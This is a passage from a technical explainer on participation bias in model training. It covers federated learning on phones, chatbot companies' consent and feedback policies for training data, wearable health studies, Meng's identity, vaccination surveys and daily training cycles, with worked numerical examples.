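Hard and colleagues had more success with two new methods that close each round early but still accept late updates. In the first, FARe-DUST, the server adds late updates to a stored total for the round in which they began, and uses the stored totals to build "teacher" models. Clients in later rounds train partly to match a teacher's predictions, so they learn indirectly from the slow clients. On Stack Overflow, this gave 25.0% accuracy on the slow clients' topics in about four days. The second, FeAST-on-MSG, builds a separate model that incorporates the late updates. It reached 99.3% accuracy on the slow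 clients' digits, but its overall accuracy was the lowest of the methods tested. The researchers attributed this to tuning it too strongly for the slow clients' data.

In these simulations, the researchers decided which data the slow clients would have, so the results don't show how often real slow phones hold distinctive data. Hard and colleagues suggest that a speech model could make more errors on some dialects if their speakers tended to have slower phones. The researchers also selected clients at random, whereas slow phones probably connect less often in practice, and a better way of using late updates can't help a phone that never gets into a round.

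Rare data can also lose influence in asynchronous training. According to *FedRAW* (2026), clients with rare labels may report less often, and standard methods don't give their updates extra weight to compensate.

### How concentrated training becomes

Yang, Wang and colleagues used their keyboard trace to estimate the combined effect of availability and speed. They simulated training twice on the same data, once in an idealised version where all phones had the same hardware and were always available, and once in a realistic version where phones had different processors and connections and followed the recorded patterns of availability. In each round, the server chose 100 available phones at random and ignored any that missed the deadline.

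The 30% of phones that did the most work accounted for 54% of all computation in the idealised version and 81% in the realistic one. With an equal split, their share would have been 30%. Their share was higher even in the idealised version, probably because phones held different amounts of data and some were selected more often by chance.

Availability caused most of the extra concentration, because a phone's total contribution depended mainly on how often it could start training. When the researchers gave all phones the same hardware but kept the recorded availability, the work was about as concentrated as in the full realistic version. Hardware mattered more once a phone had been selected. In training on the keyboard users' own text, differences in hardware caused about 14% of selected phones to fail, compared with 2.5% for changes in availability. Slow phones therefore lost many updates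 they had begun.

In simulations with thousands of phones, training reached nearly every phone within 12 hours in the idealised version but took more than 48 hours in the realistic one. In the realistic version, the model reached its target accuracy after 6 to 24 hours, when up to 30% of phones had still never taken part. The server did not use over-selection, which would have put slow phones at a further disadvantage.

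## How consent and feedback select users

A company that collects data on its own servers doesn't need its users' phones to be charging or fast. It still learns more from some people than from others, because users differ in whether they let the company train on their data, how often they rate its product and how much they use it. For example, the large AI companies train their chatbots partly on users' conversations and publish rules about which conversations they may use.

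### Which conversations may train a chatbot

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out. Opting out keeps new conversations out of training. A parent can make this choice for a linked teenager's account.

Google may use chats to improve its models while a setting called "Keep activity" is on, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in October 2026. Human reviewers also read some of these chats and suggest better responses, which Google uses to improve later answers. When the setting is off, Google doesn't train on future chats unless the user sends feedback, though it may still turn chats into anonymised data to improve its services.

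According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may train on chats and coding sessions from personal Claude accounts if the user allows it. Anthropic changed how it asks for this permission in 2025. Wheeler (2025) described the change in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for Open Terms Archive, which tracks the terms of online services. Previously, Anthropic trained only on data from users who had turned on a setting that allowed it, but the new terms let it train on a user's data unless the user turned the setting off. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* presented the same change as giving users a choice.

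Many people never change their settings, so the default affects whose data trains the model. If users have to opt in, these people are left out, and the company learns from an unusual group who took the trouble to agree. An opt-out rule includes them and leaves out only those who object, so it probably produces more representative data, although some of the people it includes may not know they have agreed to anything.

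The three companies' rules are now similar.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary personal chats | May train models unless the user opts out | May train models if the user's setting allows it | May train models while "Keep activity" is on |
| Temporary or incognito chats | Not for training | Not for training | Not for training |
| Chats with feedback | May train models, even after an opt-out | May train models | May be used to improve services, even with "Keep activity" off |
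| Business accounts | Not for training by default | Not for training by default | Not for training outside the customer's organisation without permission |

If Anthropic's checks flag a conversation for safety review, the company may use it to train models that detect violations of its rules, whether or not the user has agreed to training in general. These safety models can therefore learn from a different set of people than those who agreed.

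Users can also exclude single conversations, so the same person may be in the training population for some topics but not others. Someone might ask for recipes in an ordinary chat and switch to a temporary one to ask about a medical problem or a debt. If many people do this, sensitive questions will be less common in the training data than among the questions users ask.

### What the rules leave out

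Business use is probably the largest gap in the user data that trains models. By default, OpenAI does not train on data from the Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare versions of ChatGPT. It also does not train on data from its API, which other companies use to build its models into their own software, unless the customer opts in. *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic's page for commercial products, describes the same policy for work and government accounts and its API. Google makes a similar promise to organisations that use Workspace.

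People with these accounts use the companies' models, but the companies normally don't train on their conversations. Whether a conversation can be used for training depends more on the kind of account than on the kind of work. A lawyer who drafts a contract on a personal account can contribute to training, but normally can't if she drafts it on her firm's account.

Suppose that business accounts produce 40% of a chatbot's conversations, and that 25% of business conversations are about contracts, compared with 5% of personal ones. Contracts then make up 13% of all conversations, and excluding business accounts lowers their share to 5%. If people who have opted out produce half of the personal conversations about contracts and a fifth of the other personal conversations, contracts make up only about 3% of the conversations that the company may use.

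Users may differ in the answers they want as well as the topics they ask about. A manager who asks for a summary of a report might want three lines, while a student might want a full page. If the student has a personal account and the manager has a business one, the company will see more reactions from people like the student.

Outsiders can't calculate the real gap from these rules. They would need to know how much use comes from business accounts, how many people opt out and what those people talk about. The rules also cover only what a company is allowed to do, and it might train on just a small sample of the conversations available to it. Other data can fill some gaps, and a company could, for example, pay lawyers to write and grade answers about contracts. The rules show that some users' conversations are normally excluded, but they don't show how those conversations differ from the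 rest or whether the model serves the excluded users worse.

### Who rates the answers

Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and a company can use the ratings to train a model to give answers that people prefer. Few people press the buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) studied 372 users of Cider Chat, an AI assistant for programmers, over nine weeks. They rated about 200 of the roughly 36,000 turns in their 6,300 or so conversations, or 0.6%. The ratings came from about 120 conversations, so at most about a third of the users rated anything.

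These counts show how little of the product's use the ratings cover, but not whether the people who rated answers differed from those who didn't, or whether a model trained on the ratings would serve those who didn't rate worse. Research on product reviews gives some reason to expect a difference. *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions* (Zhu et al., 2022) cites earlier findings that people with very good or very bad experiences are more likely to post reviews than people with moderate ones.

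If chatbot users behave the same way, ratings will give a distorted picture of the product. For example, if users like 90% of answers, and rate 1% of the answers they like and 5% of those they don't, only about 64% of the ratings will be positive.

Differences between groups of users are more serious for training. Suppose that beginners and experts ask a chatbot the same questions equally often. Beginners prefer long explanations and experts prefer short ones, but beginners rate answers three times as often. Three-quarters of the ratings will come from beginners, so a model trained on them will tend to give everyone long explanations. This happens even though both groups ask the same questions, because they disagree about which answers are best.

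Feedback can also override a refusal of consent. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out rates an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. When a Gemini user with "Keep activity" off sends feedback, Google collects context that can include the last 24 hours of that person's chats. Anthropic may likewise train on conversations from commercial accounts if the user sends feedback. For people whose other conversations are excluded, the company therefore gets mainly the ones they chose to rate, which may have gone unusually well or badly.

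A company can estimate satisfaction from what users write instead of relying on feedback buttons. The Cider Chat researchers tried this with programmers' prompts, one of which read "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!" This method can draw on many more conversations, but it has its own selection effect. The programmers expressed negative feelings more readily than positive ones, so a satisfied user who moved on to the next task would leave little evidence of it.

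### When heavy users supply most of the data

Training on phones often underrepresents heavy users. Their phones are idle less often, and in Meta's Papaya experiment, over-selection mainly harmed the clients with the most data. When a company instead collects data centrally, a person who has 100 conversations a week can supply 100 times as much data as a person who has one.

Whether this makes the training population unrepresentative depends on how the company counts its users. Suppose person $i$ has $n_i$ conversations and the company trains on a fraction $c_i$ of them. That person's shares of the use and of the training are

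$$u_i = \frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}, \qquad q_i = \frac{c_i\, n_i}{\sum_j c_j\, n_j}$$

If $c_i$ is the same for everyone, the two shares are equal and there is no participation bias, but the model may still suit most people badly. If 5% of users have half of all the conversations, their needs count for as much in training as those of the other 95% combined. A company that wants to serve each person equally well would have to give each person, rather than each conversation, equal weight.

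Participation bias arises when heavy users also have a higher $c_i$. This could happen if people who use a product often are less likely to opt out, or if engineers discard accounts with too little history to be useful.

Heavy use can also distort a company's measure of user satisfaction. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023) describes how a survey of everyone who used an assistant in a given period misses some dissatisfied users, because they are less likely to return. In the paper's simple model, a share $s$ of users are satisfied, and their chance of returning is higher than that of dissatisfied users by $\Delta p$. If other users replace those who leave, and the same share $s$ of the replacements are satisfied, the survey overstates satisfaction by $s(1-s)\Delta p$. For example, if 70% of users are satisfied and their chance of returning is 20 percentage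 points higher, the survey would show 74.2% satisfaction. This example does not measure the size of the effect in a real product.

### Health studies that use people's own devices

Health researchers have measured some of these differences directly, because they often know their participants' age, income and ethnicity. Many studies save money by asking participants to use their own phone, watch or fitness tracker, which excludes people who don't have one. *More Americans own wearables, connected health devices* (Olsen, 2026) reports survey findings from the digital health firm Rock Health that US users of these devices are typically healthier and wealthier than other people, so those who could benefit most from monitoring are less likely to have it.

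As with phone keyboards, the training data leaves out people who don't own a device, which becomes a problem once they start to use the product. For example, a hospital might lend trackers to its patients and rely on a model trained on data from people who had bought their own.

All of Us, a large research programme of the US National Institutes of Health, lets participants share data from a Fitbit they already own. *Participant Contributions to Person-Generated Health Data Research Using Mobile Devices*, a review of such research, notes that those who did were more likely than participants overall to be White, earn more than $25,000 a year and have a college or advanced degree.

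The programme also gave Fitbits to some participants, which helps show what a study of owners alone would miss. *11 million days of longitudinal Fitbit data reveal novel future health insights* compares these participants with those who used their own devices. The group given Fitbits had lower proportions of women and White participants, and a higher proportion of people with incomes below $35,000. They also took fewer steps on a typical day, so the two groups differed in the data a model would learn from as well as in their backgrounds.

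Giving people devices did not remove every difference. Participants with Fitbit data, from either source, were still less likely to be Black or Hispanic than the wider group whose health records the programme held, and more likely to be women and to drink alcohol. They did not differ in age or body mass index. Combining types of data can narrow the group again. *The All of Us Research Program's wearables dataset* covers 59,018 people with Fitbit data, of whom 82% also answered a survey on topics such as their neighbourhood and stress, so a model that needed both types of data could not be trained on the other 18%.

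All of these are differences in composition. They don't show how much worse a model trained on Fitbit owners would perform for other people.

Researchers often exclude more people when they clean the data. A common rule keeps only the days on which a person wore the device for at least ten hours, so someone who wears a tracker for nine hours every day contributes nothing. *Population differences in wearable device wear time* warns that this rule removes more data from some populations than from others. Researchers can instead keep every day and include the hours of wear as a variable in the statistical model. This retains all the participants, but the researcher has to assume how wear time relates to the outcome, and the device still misses whatever people did while they weren't wearing it.

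Requiring complete data can remove most of a sample. *Variability of temperature measurements recorded by a wearable device by biological sex* started with 63,153 owners of the Oura Ring, which measures signals such as skin temperature. Only 7,915 of them, about one in eight, had every type of data file and temperature readings in every month from January to November 2020.

The Oura owners also differed from the Fitbit users. Of those who answered a question about their sex, 39.9% were female, compared with 69% of the All of Us participants with Fitbit data, so findings about who is missing from one product's data may not apply to another's. The Oura researchers corrected this imbalance by choosing 300 women and 300 men, spread evenly across six age groups. But 85% of the people they chose were White, compared with 80% of the full group, so balancing a sample by age and sex may not make it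 representative in other ways.

*Detection of COVID-19 using multimodal data from a wearable device*, a separate study of the same kind of ring, did find that a model worked better for some groups than for others. Researchers trained the model on all their participants and measured its performance by AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 6.7% lower for women than for men. It was 0.90 for people in their forties and 0.73 for people under 30.

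The researchers concluded that such models need training data from diverse populations before companies or health services can rely on them widely. That is sensible advice, but the study doesn't show that unequal participation caused the gaps. The age comparison is based on 18 people in their forties and nine under 30. The difference between the sexes could also have a biological cause. Body temperature varies over the menstrual cycle, which may make an infection harder to detect however many women supply data. Researchers could test this by retraining the model with a larger share of women and the same total amount of data, then checking whether the gap narrowed.

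Even that experiment would cover only people with a ring. To measure the loss in performance for people without their own device, researchers could train one model on data from device owners and another on the same amount of data from a mix of owners and people who were given a device. They could then test both models on other people who were given a device. All of Us has collected Fitbit data from both owners and recipients.

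## How unequal participation changes the model

When some phones train more often than others, federated averaging weights each phone's data in proportion to how often that phone trains. More rounds of training bring the model closer to the best fit for this weighted data, not to the model that would serve all users best.

### Two groups of phones

Suppose a keyboard has 10,000 users who use it equally and have the same amount of data. Of these users, 80% have newer phones, which each take part in a given round with probability 0.30. The other 20% have older phones, which each take part with probability 0.05. On average, a round then includes 2,400 newer phones and 100 older ones, so older phones supply 4% of the updates.

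The model is a single number, $w$, that it predicts for everyone. The right value is 0 for people with newer phones and 10 for people with older ones, and the loss is the square of the difference between the prediction and the right value. The average loss over all users is

$$0.8\,w^2 + 0.2\,(w-10)^2$$

which is lowest at $w = 2.0$. The average over the phones in training is

$$0.96\,w^2 + 0.04\,(w-10)^2$$

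which is lowest at $w = 0.4$.

| Loss | Best model for all users ($w = 2.0$) | Best model for the phones in training ($w = 0.4$) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer phones | 4.00 | 0.16 |
| Older phones | 64.00 | 92.16 |
| Average over all users | 16.00 | 18.56 |
| Average over phones in training | 6.40 | 3.84 |

Unequal participation raises the average user's loss by 16% and the loss for users with older phones by 44%. It doesn't account for all of the loss in the older-phone group, which would be 64 even with the best single number for all users, because that number has to serve both groups and most people have newer phones.

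The last row of the table shows that if a company compared the two models only on the phones that take part in training, $w = 0.4$ would seem much better, although it is worse for users as a whole.

### Why averaging follows participation

Let $L_i(w)$ be the average loss of model $w$ on client $i$'s data, and let $S_t$ be the set of clients that take part in round $t$. In the simplest case, each participant takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ and returns $w_t - \eta \nabla L_i(w_t)$. The server averages what it receives:

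$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{i \in S_t} \nabla L_i(w_t)$$

Client $i$ has a weight of $1/|S_t|$ in the rounds it joins and zero in the others. Its average weight is its share of the training:

$$q_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{i \in S_t\}}{|S_t|}\right]$$

The expected result of a round is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[w_{t+1} \mid w_t] = w_t - \eta \sum_i q_i \nabla L_i(w_t)$$

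The sum on the right is the gradient of $\sum_i q_i L_i(w)$, so each round is, on average, a step downhill on that function. If every round has the same number of participants, $q_i$ is exactly $p_i / \sum_j p_j$. Training then approaches the minimum of

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i\, L_i(w)}{\sum_j p_j} \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad \sum_i u_i\, L_i(w)$$

where $u_i$ is the client's share of the use.

When the number of participants varies, $q_i$ can differ slightly from $p_i / \sum_j p_j$. If there are only two phones, which join independently with probabilities 0.30 and 0.05, the second has 14.3% of the total probability but gets 12.7% of the weight in rounds that have a participant. With thousands of phones, the difference is negligible. If FedAvg weights clients by their number of examples, $n_i$, as it usually does, a client's share is roughly proportional to $p_i n_i$.

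In the two-group example, suppose each phone moves the model a tenth of the way from its current value to that phone's right value. If training starts from the best model for all users, 2.0, newer phones return 1.8 and older phones return 2.8. The average is 0.96 × 1.8 + 0.04 × 2.8 = 1.84. After 50 rounds, the model is at about 0.41, which is worse for the people who will use it than the 2.0 it started from.

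This happens even though almost every older phone eventually takes part. After 100 rounds, the chance that a given older phone has never trained is 0.95 to the power of 100, or 0.6%. A company that checked which phones had trained at least once would find nearly all the phones in both groups, but older phones would still have only 4% of the influence.

### What researchers have proved

*Convergence of Agnostic Federated Averaging* (Rahimi and Kalogerias, 2025) proves a formal version of this result. "Agnostic" means that the server doesn't know the participation probabilities and simply averages the models it receives. Any subset of clients may participate in a round, with any probability, and clients may take many local steps between averages.

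The proof assumes that each client's loss is convex (its graph curves upwards like a bowl), so a model can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The gradients must be limited in size, and the parameters must stay within a bounded region. Each round's set of participants must be drawn independently from one fixed distribution. With a suitably small step size, the average of the server's models over $T$ rounds then has an expected participation-weighted loss within about $1/\sqrt{T}$ of the minimum, so halving that margin takes four times as many rounds.

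The independence assumption fails in practice, because many of the phones charging now will still be charging in a few minutes. In *Debiasing Federated Learning with Correlated Client Participation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) let a client's chance of joining depend on who took part in recent rounds. They also dropped the convexity assumption, which neural networks don't satisfy. Their guarantee is therefore weaker, since it limits the size of the gradient but doesn't ensure that the model reaches the lowest possible loss.

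Sun and colleagues' bound includes errors that shrink as training continues and one that doesn't. The permanent error depends on how far the clients' actual shares of the training are from equal, and they proved that plain averaging can't avoid it in general. They treated equal shares as the ideal, but for a product that some people use much more than others, the relevant comparison is with each client's share of the use.

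Researchers disagree about whether the participation-weighted loss is a reasonable objective. In their 2025 paper, Rahimi and Kalogerias call it the natural objective of plain averaging, and argue that it makes little sense to choose other weights and then ask whether the algorithm converges under them. *A Lightweight Method for Tackling Unknown Participation Statistics in Federated Averaging* (2023) argues that minimising this loss is generally unreasonable when the participation probabilities are unknown, because nobody then knows exactly what the objective is.

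The two papers agree on the mathematics, but the second view is more useful to a company that wants to serve all its users. A proof that FedAvg converges doesn't help that company if the resulting model is for the wrong population. Rahimi and Kalogerias (2026) come closer to the second view in *FEDERAGE*, which also gives a fuller proof of their earlier result. They distinguish how often each client reaches the server from how much the designer wants that client to count, and describe the mismatch as a distribution shift in the training objective.

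### Bias and sampling error

A model trained on a sample of users also has some error from chance. This error behaves differently from bias, and the example shows how much the two can differ in size.

The number of older phones in a round varies by chance, so if the server fitted $w$ afresh to each round's participants, the result would vary too. The fitted values would scatter around 0.4 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. If the server instead drew 2,500 phones at random from the whole population, the values would scatter around 2.0 with a standard deviation of about 0.07. Averaging the results of 100 rounds would cut both standard deviations to a tenth but would not change the gap of 1.6 between the two centres.

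The biased results are more consistent than the unbiased ones because the same value is right for almost all of the participants. Agreement between rounds is therefore not evidence that the participants are representative.

In *Exact and Linear Convergence for Federated Learning under Arbitrary Client Participation*, Ying, Li and Yang (2025) derived a limit on the error that remains after unlimited training using FedAvg with many local steps. It combines errors from the drift of clients' models during local training, the random choice of clients with different data, and biased participation. Taking smaller steps reduces the first two towards zero but doesn't reduce the third, because its term doesn't contain the step size. Their analysis requires strongly convex losses, which rules out most neural networks.

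Sampling error also disappears if every client takes part in every round. *On Federated Averaging with Partial Participation under a General Variance Condition* (2026) gives a bound that multiplies this error by $(n-S)/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of clients and $S$ is the number in each round. The factor is 0.11 when 9 of 10 hospitals take part but 0.9995 when 500 of a million phones do, so training on phones has to rely on averaging over many rounds to reduce this error.

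### When unequal participation does no lasting harm

If both groups have the same data, it doesn't matter which trains more. For example, if the right value were 3 for everyone, any mixture of the two groups would lead to $w = 3$. Ying and colleagues proved more generally that, for strongly convex losses, FedAvg reaches the best model however unequally clients participate, as long as they all have the same loss function.

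Identical data is more than the result needs. Let $w^*$ be the best model for all users. With convex losses, it is also the best model for the training population if

$$\sum_i (q_i - u_i)\, \nabla L_i(w^*) = 0$$

This holds when the clients that train too much and those that train too little would, on balance, push the model in the same direction. In a large population, they would do so if differences in clients' data were unrelated to how often they train.

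Groups with different data can also escape lasting harm if the model can tell them apart. Suppose the model knows the type of phone and can predict one number, $a$, for newer phones and another, $b$, for older ones. The training loss becomes

$$0.96\,a^2 + 0.04\,(b-10)^2$$

and its minimum is at $a = 0$ and $b = 10$, which are the right values for both groups. Changing the weights from 0.96 and 0.04 to 0.8 and 0.2 doesn't move this minimum, because improving one group's prediction no longer costs the other group anything.

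The older group still has to wait longer for a good model. If each older phone again moves $b$ a tenth of the way towards 10, and newer phones leave it unchanged, halving the error in $b$ takes about 170 rounds when older phones supply 4% of the updates, compared with 34 rounds when they supply 20%. If the company stops training once the average loss is no longer falling noticeably, the older group may be left with an unfinished model.

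The model also needs enough data on each group. Suppose the right values for older phones vary from person to person around an average of 10, with a standard deviation of 5. An estimate of $b$ from 100 older phones has a standard error of 0.5, compared with 0.22 from 500. This is sampling error, so collecting data from more phones reduces it even if older phones remain 4% of the total. If no older phones take part in training, however, $b$ stays at its starting value, and knowing the type of phone does not help.

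Real models fall between these extremes. Even without group labels, a language model can sometimes use the earlier words in a message to predict whether the writer wants "tube" or "subway", but many messages contain no such clue.

Rahimi and Kalogerias's 2026 experiments suggest that the effect can vary widely. They divided each of three image collections among 30 simulated clients, with at most two types of image per client. When the three clients with the rarest types seldom took part, FedAvg's accuracy fell from 75.1% to 61.8% on pictures of clothing, but only from 79.5% to 78.2% on handwritten digits and from 51.4% to 50.6% on small colour photographs. The results for clothing and digits had standard deviations of 5 to 11 percentage points, so the exact differences are uncertain. Average accuracy can also understate the loss for the three clients that rarely trained.

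### Meng's identity

Statisticians have long studied the same problem in surveys, where some people are more likely to respond than others. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) derives an exact formula for the error in an average when the data include only part of a population.

Let $G_j$ be the quantity of interest for person $j$, and let $R_j$ be 1 if that person is in the data and 0 otherwise. The average of $G$ among the people in the data is $\mathbb{E}(RG)/\mathbb{E}(R)$, where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the whole population. Subtracting the true average gives

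$$\frac{\mathbb{E}(RG)}{\mathbb{E}(R)} - \mathbb{E}(G) = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R,G)}{\mathbb{E}(R)}$$

The denominator is $f$, the fraction of the population in the data. Because $R$ is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. The covariance is the correlation, $\rho$, times the two standard deviations, so

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $G$ in the population. The formula is pure algebra and holds however people came to be in the data, provided that the recorded values are correct.

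In the two-group example, $G$ is the right value for each user, and the fitted number $w$ is simply its average among the participants. An average round includes a quarter of the phones, so $f = 0.25$ and the middle term is $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.73. A fifth of the values are 10 and the rest are 0, which gives $\sigma = 4$. The covariance is 0.1 − 0.25 × 2 = −0.4, and dividing it by the standard deviations, 0.433 and 4, gives $\rho = -0.23$. The error is then

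$$-0.231 \times 1.732 \times 4 = -1.6$$

which is the difference between 0.4 and 2.0.

With a correlation of −0.23, the 2,500 participants estimate the average about as accurately as six phones chosen at random would. A random sample of $n$ phones has an expected squared error of about $\sigma^2/n$. Setting this equal to the participants' squared error gives $16/n = 1.6^2$, so $n = 6.25$.

Even very weak correlations matter in large populations. Using survey data from the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between voting for Donald Trump and being in the survey data, so Trump's voters were very slightly underrepresented. With a correlation that small, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as those from a random sample of 400.

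This is because random sampling produces smaller correlations as the population grows, but people's reasons for taking part don't weaken. For a given correlation, the error relative to the standard error of a random sample of the same size grows with the square root of the population. In the example, the error is 23 times that standard error. With a million users and the same participation rates, it would be 231 times.

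Meng's formula concerns averages, and he described predictions for individuals as a harder problem. The formula still applies to one step of training a more complex model. If $G_j$ is one component of client $j$'s gradient, and the server weights participants equally, the formula gives the exact difference between the average of that component among participants and its average among all clients. The effect on training therefore depends on the correlation between taking part and the change a client would make to the model.

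### Large surveys of US vaccination

The accuracy of vaccination surveys in 2021 was unusually easy to check because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published counts of how many people had received a vaccine. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of US adults with these counts.

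| Survey | How it found people | Typical responses | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | Invitations to active Facebook users | 250,000 a week | 17 percentage points |
| Census Household Pulse | Texts and emails to households with known contact details | 75,000 per wave | 14 percentage points |
| Axios–Ipsos | Panel recruited from postal addresses | 1,000 per wave | 4.2 percentage points |

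The smallest survey, Axios–Ipsos, was the most accurate. Its margins of error were wider than the Facebook survey's, and they included the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey's estimates for April were no better than those from a random sample of fewer than 10 people. Its stated margin of error was tiny because standard formulas assume that the sample is unbiased and give a smaller margin as the number of responses grows.

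All three surveys weighted their responses to make up for missing groups. Facebook's weights covered age and gender but not education or race. Even after weighting, people with no education beyond high school, who were less likely to be vaccinated, made up 21% of its sample, compared with 39% of US adults. The Census survey did adjust for education and race but still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May. Bradley and colleagues suggest that both surveys may also have missed people in rural areas or with particular political views.

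To separate the effect of weighting from that of recruitment, the researchers applied Facebook's weighting variables to responses from one March wave of the Axios–Ipsos survey. The error rose by only one point, leaving the estimate two points too high, while Facebook's was 11 points too high in the same period. Weighting by the same characteristics worked much better on responses from a carefully recruited panel.

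The errors grew from a few points in January to those in the table. This could happen even if people's willingness to answer surveys never changed. Early in 2021, eligibility rules largely determined who was vaccinated. Later, personal choice mattered more, and people who chose vaccination may also have been more likely to answer surveys. A keyboard model's errors could grow in a similar way. If owners of older phones adopted a new expression first, participation rules that had caused little bias would start to cause more.

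*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found the same pattern in India. Facebook's survey there had a median of 25,000 responses and an average error of 37%, while a survey with a median of 2,700 responses had an average error of 14%.

Small surveys aren't necessarily more accurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three more small or medium-sized online surveys, and two missed the CDC figure. Axios–Ipsos also worded its question differently, which may partly explain why its result differed from the others. The CDC's counts were imperfect, but even allowing for a 5% error in them, the Facebook survey was at least 14 points too high.

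The comparison with federated learning has limits, since these surveys estimated a single average, while a model can give different users different predictions. The surveys also had an outside benchmark, but a company usually can't see the right answers on phones that never take part, so it can't calculate the correlation in Meng's formula from its training data alone.

### Why more participants of the same kind don't help

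In Meng's formula, a larger $f$ makes the middle term smaller, so adding participants reduces the error if the correlation stays the same. But the correlation often changes, and then the error may not fall.

If the company relaxes its rules and both groups in the example take part twice as often, with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.10, half of all phones join each round. The middle term falls from 1.73 to 1, but the correlation strengthens from −0.23 to −0.40. The error is therefore −0.40 × 1 × 4 = −1.6, the same as before. Older phones still supply 4% of the updates, and the model still approaches 0.4.

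| Change | Participants per round | Older phones' share | Fitted value | Loss over all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,500 | 4.0% | 0.40 | 18.56 |
| Both groups take part twice as often | 5,000 | 4.0% | 0.40 | 18.56 |
| Only newer phones take part twice as often | 4,900 | 2.0% | 0.20 | 19.23 |
| Only older phones take part twice as often | 2,600 | 7.7% | 0.77 | 17.51 |

Adding 100 older phones to each round improves the model more than adding 2,500 phones in the existing proportions. Adding 2,400 newer phones makes the model worse. A company could also leave participation as it is and give older phones' updates more weight, if it knew how often each phone took part.

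More participants of the same kind would help only as the fraction taking part approached the whole population. Once newer phones take part all the time, any further increase has to come from older phones.

A waiting period, which makes a phone sit out several rounds after it trains, can also change the mix. Companies introduced such rules mainly to protect privacy, but Sun and colleagues showed that longer waits tend to make participation more equal. Suppose the server picks one of three phones each round, with chances of 60%, 30% and 10%. If a phone has to sit out one round after training, the long-run shares become 44%, 39% and 17%. With a wait of two rounds, the phones take turns and each gets a third. These figures assume that a phone is available whenever its turn comes. In practice, a long wait can leave too few phones to choose from and slow training.

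## Daily cycles in who is training

Phones usually qualify for training at night, which comes at different times in different places. Suppose every phone could train only from midnight to 6 a.m. local time. In winter, phones in New York would train from 5:00 to 11:00 Coordinated Universal Time and phones in India from 18:30 to 0:30, so no round would include both. Phones in Germany and Nigeria, which share a time zone in winter, would train together. Which rounds a country's phones join therefore depends mainly on its longitude, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes the result as a strong geographic bias in the data.

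The cycle affects whose data the model learns from. It doesn't determine when people typed that data, because apps store examples on the phone, and a phone that trains at 2 a.m. may use text from any time of day.

A daily cycle can harm a model even if every group gets its fair share of the training over a week. If the model learns from one group for hours and then from another, it can lose much of what it learned from the first.

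### What Google observed

Bonawitz and colleagues found that the number of phones taking part at any one time varied by a factor of four over 24 hours in a mainly US population. Google's server completed more rounds at night, when more phones were available. Phones also dropped out more often during the day because their owners were more likely to pick them up. The server accounts for the daily cycle when it schedules phones to reconnect, which prevents overload at peak hours but can't make more phones eligible during the day.

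If the phones available by day and by night held similar data, a fourfold swing would only slow down daytime training. Google's search suggestion model for Gboard gives some evidence that their data differed. Yang, Andrew and colleagues tried to run a round every five minutes with 100 phones, but accepted as few as 80, and at least 80% of those had to report within two minutes. Completed rounds peaked around midnight Pacific time and almost stopped around noon, partly because fewer phones were available and partly because other training jobs competed for them.

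The researchers also sent the current model to phones just to measure its loss on the phones' data. This evaluation loss was highest during the North American day, when few phones were available, and fell at night.

The researchers had two explanations for why the daytime phones were unusual. Many were in and around India, where it is 1:30 a.m. when it is noon in California. These phones had slipped through the locale rule because they were set to American English by default. Less reliable power and networks there also contributed to the low number of completed rounds. The researchers also suggested that some of the phones might be older ones with worn batteries. They didn't report the loss separately by country or by age of phone, so the size of each effect is unknown.

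The higher loss during the day probably came mostly from testing the model on people it served less well, not from the model getting worse. The evaluation used whichever phones were available, so the people whose data it covered changed with the hour. Few rounds finished around noon, so the model probably changed little then. Google could have checked this explanation by measuring the loss of one fixed model over 24 hours. The researchers also suggested unrepresentative training phones as one possible reason why the model did slightly less well in live use than in training.

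### A model of the daily cycle

Eichner, Koren and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-Cyclic Stochastic Gradient Descent*, analysed how such a cycle affects training. In their block-cyclic model, each day has $m$ blocks, such as six blocks of four hours, which repeat in the same order. Examples in block $i$ come from that block's own distribution, $\mathcal{D}_i$. Training takes $n$ steps in each block, with a new example at each step, and lasts $K$ days, so the total number of steps is $T = Kmn$. The aim is to minimise the average loss over all blocks,

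$$F(w) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} F_i(w)$$

where $F_i(w)$ is the expected loss of model $w$ on examples from block $i$. Every block has the same length and the same weight, so no group trains too little. Any harm comes from the order of training.

A small example shows why the latest block has so much influence. As in the earlier example with two groups of phones, the model is a single number, $w$, and the loss is the squared difference from the right value. Suppose half the phones train at night and have a right value of 0, while the other half train by day and have a right value of 10. The best single value is 5, with an average loss of 25. If each round moves $w$ a tenth of the way towards the current group's value and each block has 50 rounds, $w$ is about 0.05 at the end of every night and 9.95 at the end of every day. Both values give an average loss over the two groups of about 49.5,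 almost twice the minimum. If the server could mix both groups in every round, $w$ would settle near 5.

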